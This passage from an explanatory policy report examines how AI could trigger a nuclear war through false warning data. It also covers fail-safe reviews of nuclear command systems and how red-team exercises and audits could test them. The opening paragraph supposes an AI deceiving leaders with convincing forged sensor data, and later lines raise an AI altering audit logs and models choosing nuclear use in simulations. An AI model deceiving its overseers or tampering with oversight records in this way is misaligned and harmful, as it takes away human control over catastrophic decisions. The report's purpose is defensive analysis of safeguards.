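An AI would need much less to start a nuclear war with false warning data than to cause human extinction. It would need access to the warning system and enough skill to make the false data convincing. It would not need to control any weapon, because a deceived leader would order the launch, or to outlast human civilisation. It would not need to want extinction, or even war, if it mistook a real network for a test. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear war caused by corrupted warning could.

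The study's standard is too strict to measure nuclear safety. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would not meet it, since more than 800,000 people would survive. RAND examined the three threats mainly one at a time, though it acknowledged that a combination would be more dangerous and that a shattered society would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

*Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (Williams, 2026) reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* said in October 2026 that a nuclear war causing global famine could, in the most extreme scenarios, lead to extinction by 2100, though the commission considers this improbable. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely" leave survivors. The disagreement hardly matters for a government choosing a posture, because either outcome would be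 a catastrophe worth preventing.

### How could a government learn whether its safeguards hold?

A *fail-safe review* is a periodic, independent examination of a state's nuclear systems to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Failsafe Reviews* defines such reviews as covering doctrines and postures as well as equipment and procedures. The broader scope matters here because a review of sensors alone could improve them without addressing whether anyone should launch on their warnings.

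The United States completed its first such review in 1992, under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits it with more than 50 protective steps. Much of the report is still secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes how the committee protected its independence by taking briefings from outside experts, using red teams (groups that play the adversary) and considering dissenting views. The review's clearest result was the addition of coded locks to the weapons on American missile submarines, apparently completed in 1996 or 1997.

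The committee also studied devices that could destroy a weapon after launch. Such a device might have let the launch-on-warning state destroy its missiles at minute 35, when its leader knew of the mistake and the missiles were still in flight. But anyone who could forge the destruct signal could stop a genuine retaliation. Little public information exists about what the committee recommended on these devices or what the Pentagon did with the recommendations.

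In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered a review similar to Kirkpatrick's. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the new review was to cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack, and its aims included preventing a launch caused by false warning. NTI reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Very little about their findings is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they tested false data in several streams at once.

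Other official checks are also hard to judge. U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess every year whether the system could operate through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another "country or entity" the commanders identify. That wording may be broad enough to cover an AI system. But a warning network can keep operating while it delivers false data, so the assessors would also have to test whether the data are accurate. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined command after a nuclear attack, which a ride-out posture depends on, but the whole report is classified.

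In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that cover AI. Like Shanahan, NTI considers human control insufficient, and it warns that AI could leave leaders so little time to decide that they have to rely on it. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. NTI warns that these assumptions may no longer be valid. A review would need both AI developers and nuclear operators, because people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

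A useful review would run an exercise similar to the 200-missile scenario, with satellite, radar and intelligence data all corrupted at once. Reviewers could then add the hotline or an outside source and measure how long officers take to find reliable evidence that contradicts the false data. They should repeat the exercise with a hidden attack, because a team trained only to doubt alarms might become too slow to notice a real attack.

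Red teams should also test the rules that people would follow in a crisis, when commanders may drop peacetime checks. For example, they should find out whether anything remains of NORAD's old rule that an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis counted as a sign of attack.

AI tools need tests of their own. Agahi suggests that AI could spot unusual sensor readings and help operators recognise faulty equipment. Reviewers should test it on forged readings designed to look normal. If an AI system drafts a leader's options, they should also measure what it tends to recommend. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The study is weak evidence about a system built for military use, but it is a good reason to check. For AI used close to nuclear operations, the Federation of American Scientists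 recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system. The logs would have to be stored where the AI could not alter them.

Realistic exercises can themselves cause false warnings, as a training tape did in 1979. Reviewers should run them on a separate copy of the system, with no connection that could carry a simulated attack into the real one. Tests on the copy would miss any weakness that exists only in the real system's connections, so inspectors would have to examine those separately.

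Even a long series of successful exercises would be weaker evidence than it seems. If officers exposed the deception in all of 20 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Bringing that limit below 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a failure. A real adversary might also use a method that none of the trials included. Reviews are therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at certifying that a state can safely launch on warning, which is far harder than checking that a safed missile cannot launch.

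Governments can begin this work without a treaty or other agreement with a rival. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. That list does not include Russia, which has less time than the United States to resolve an alarm. Reviews will also have to be more frequent. About thirty years passed between the two American reviews, but an AI supplier may update its software several times a year, and each update could change how the system responds to false data.
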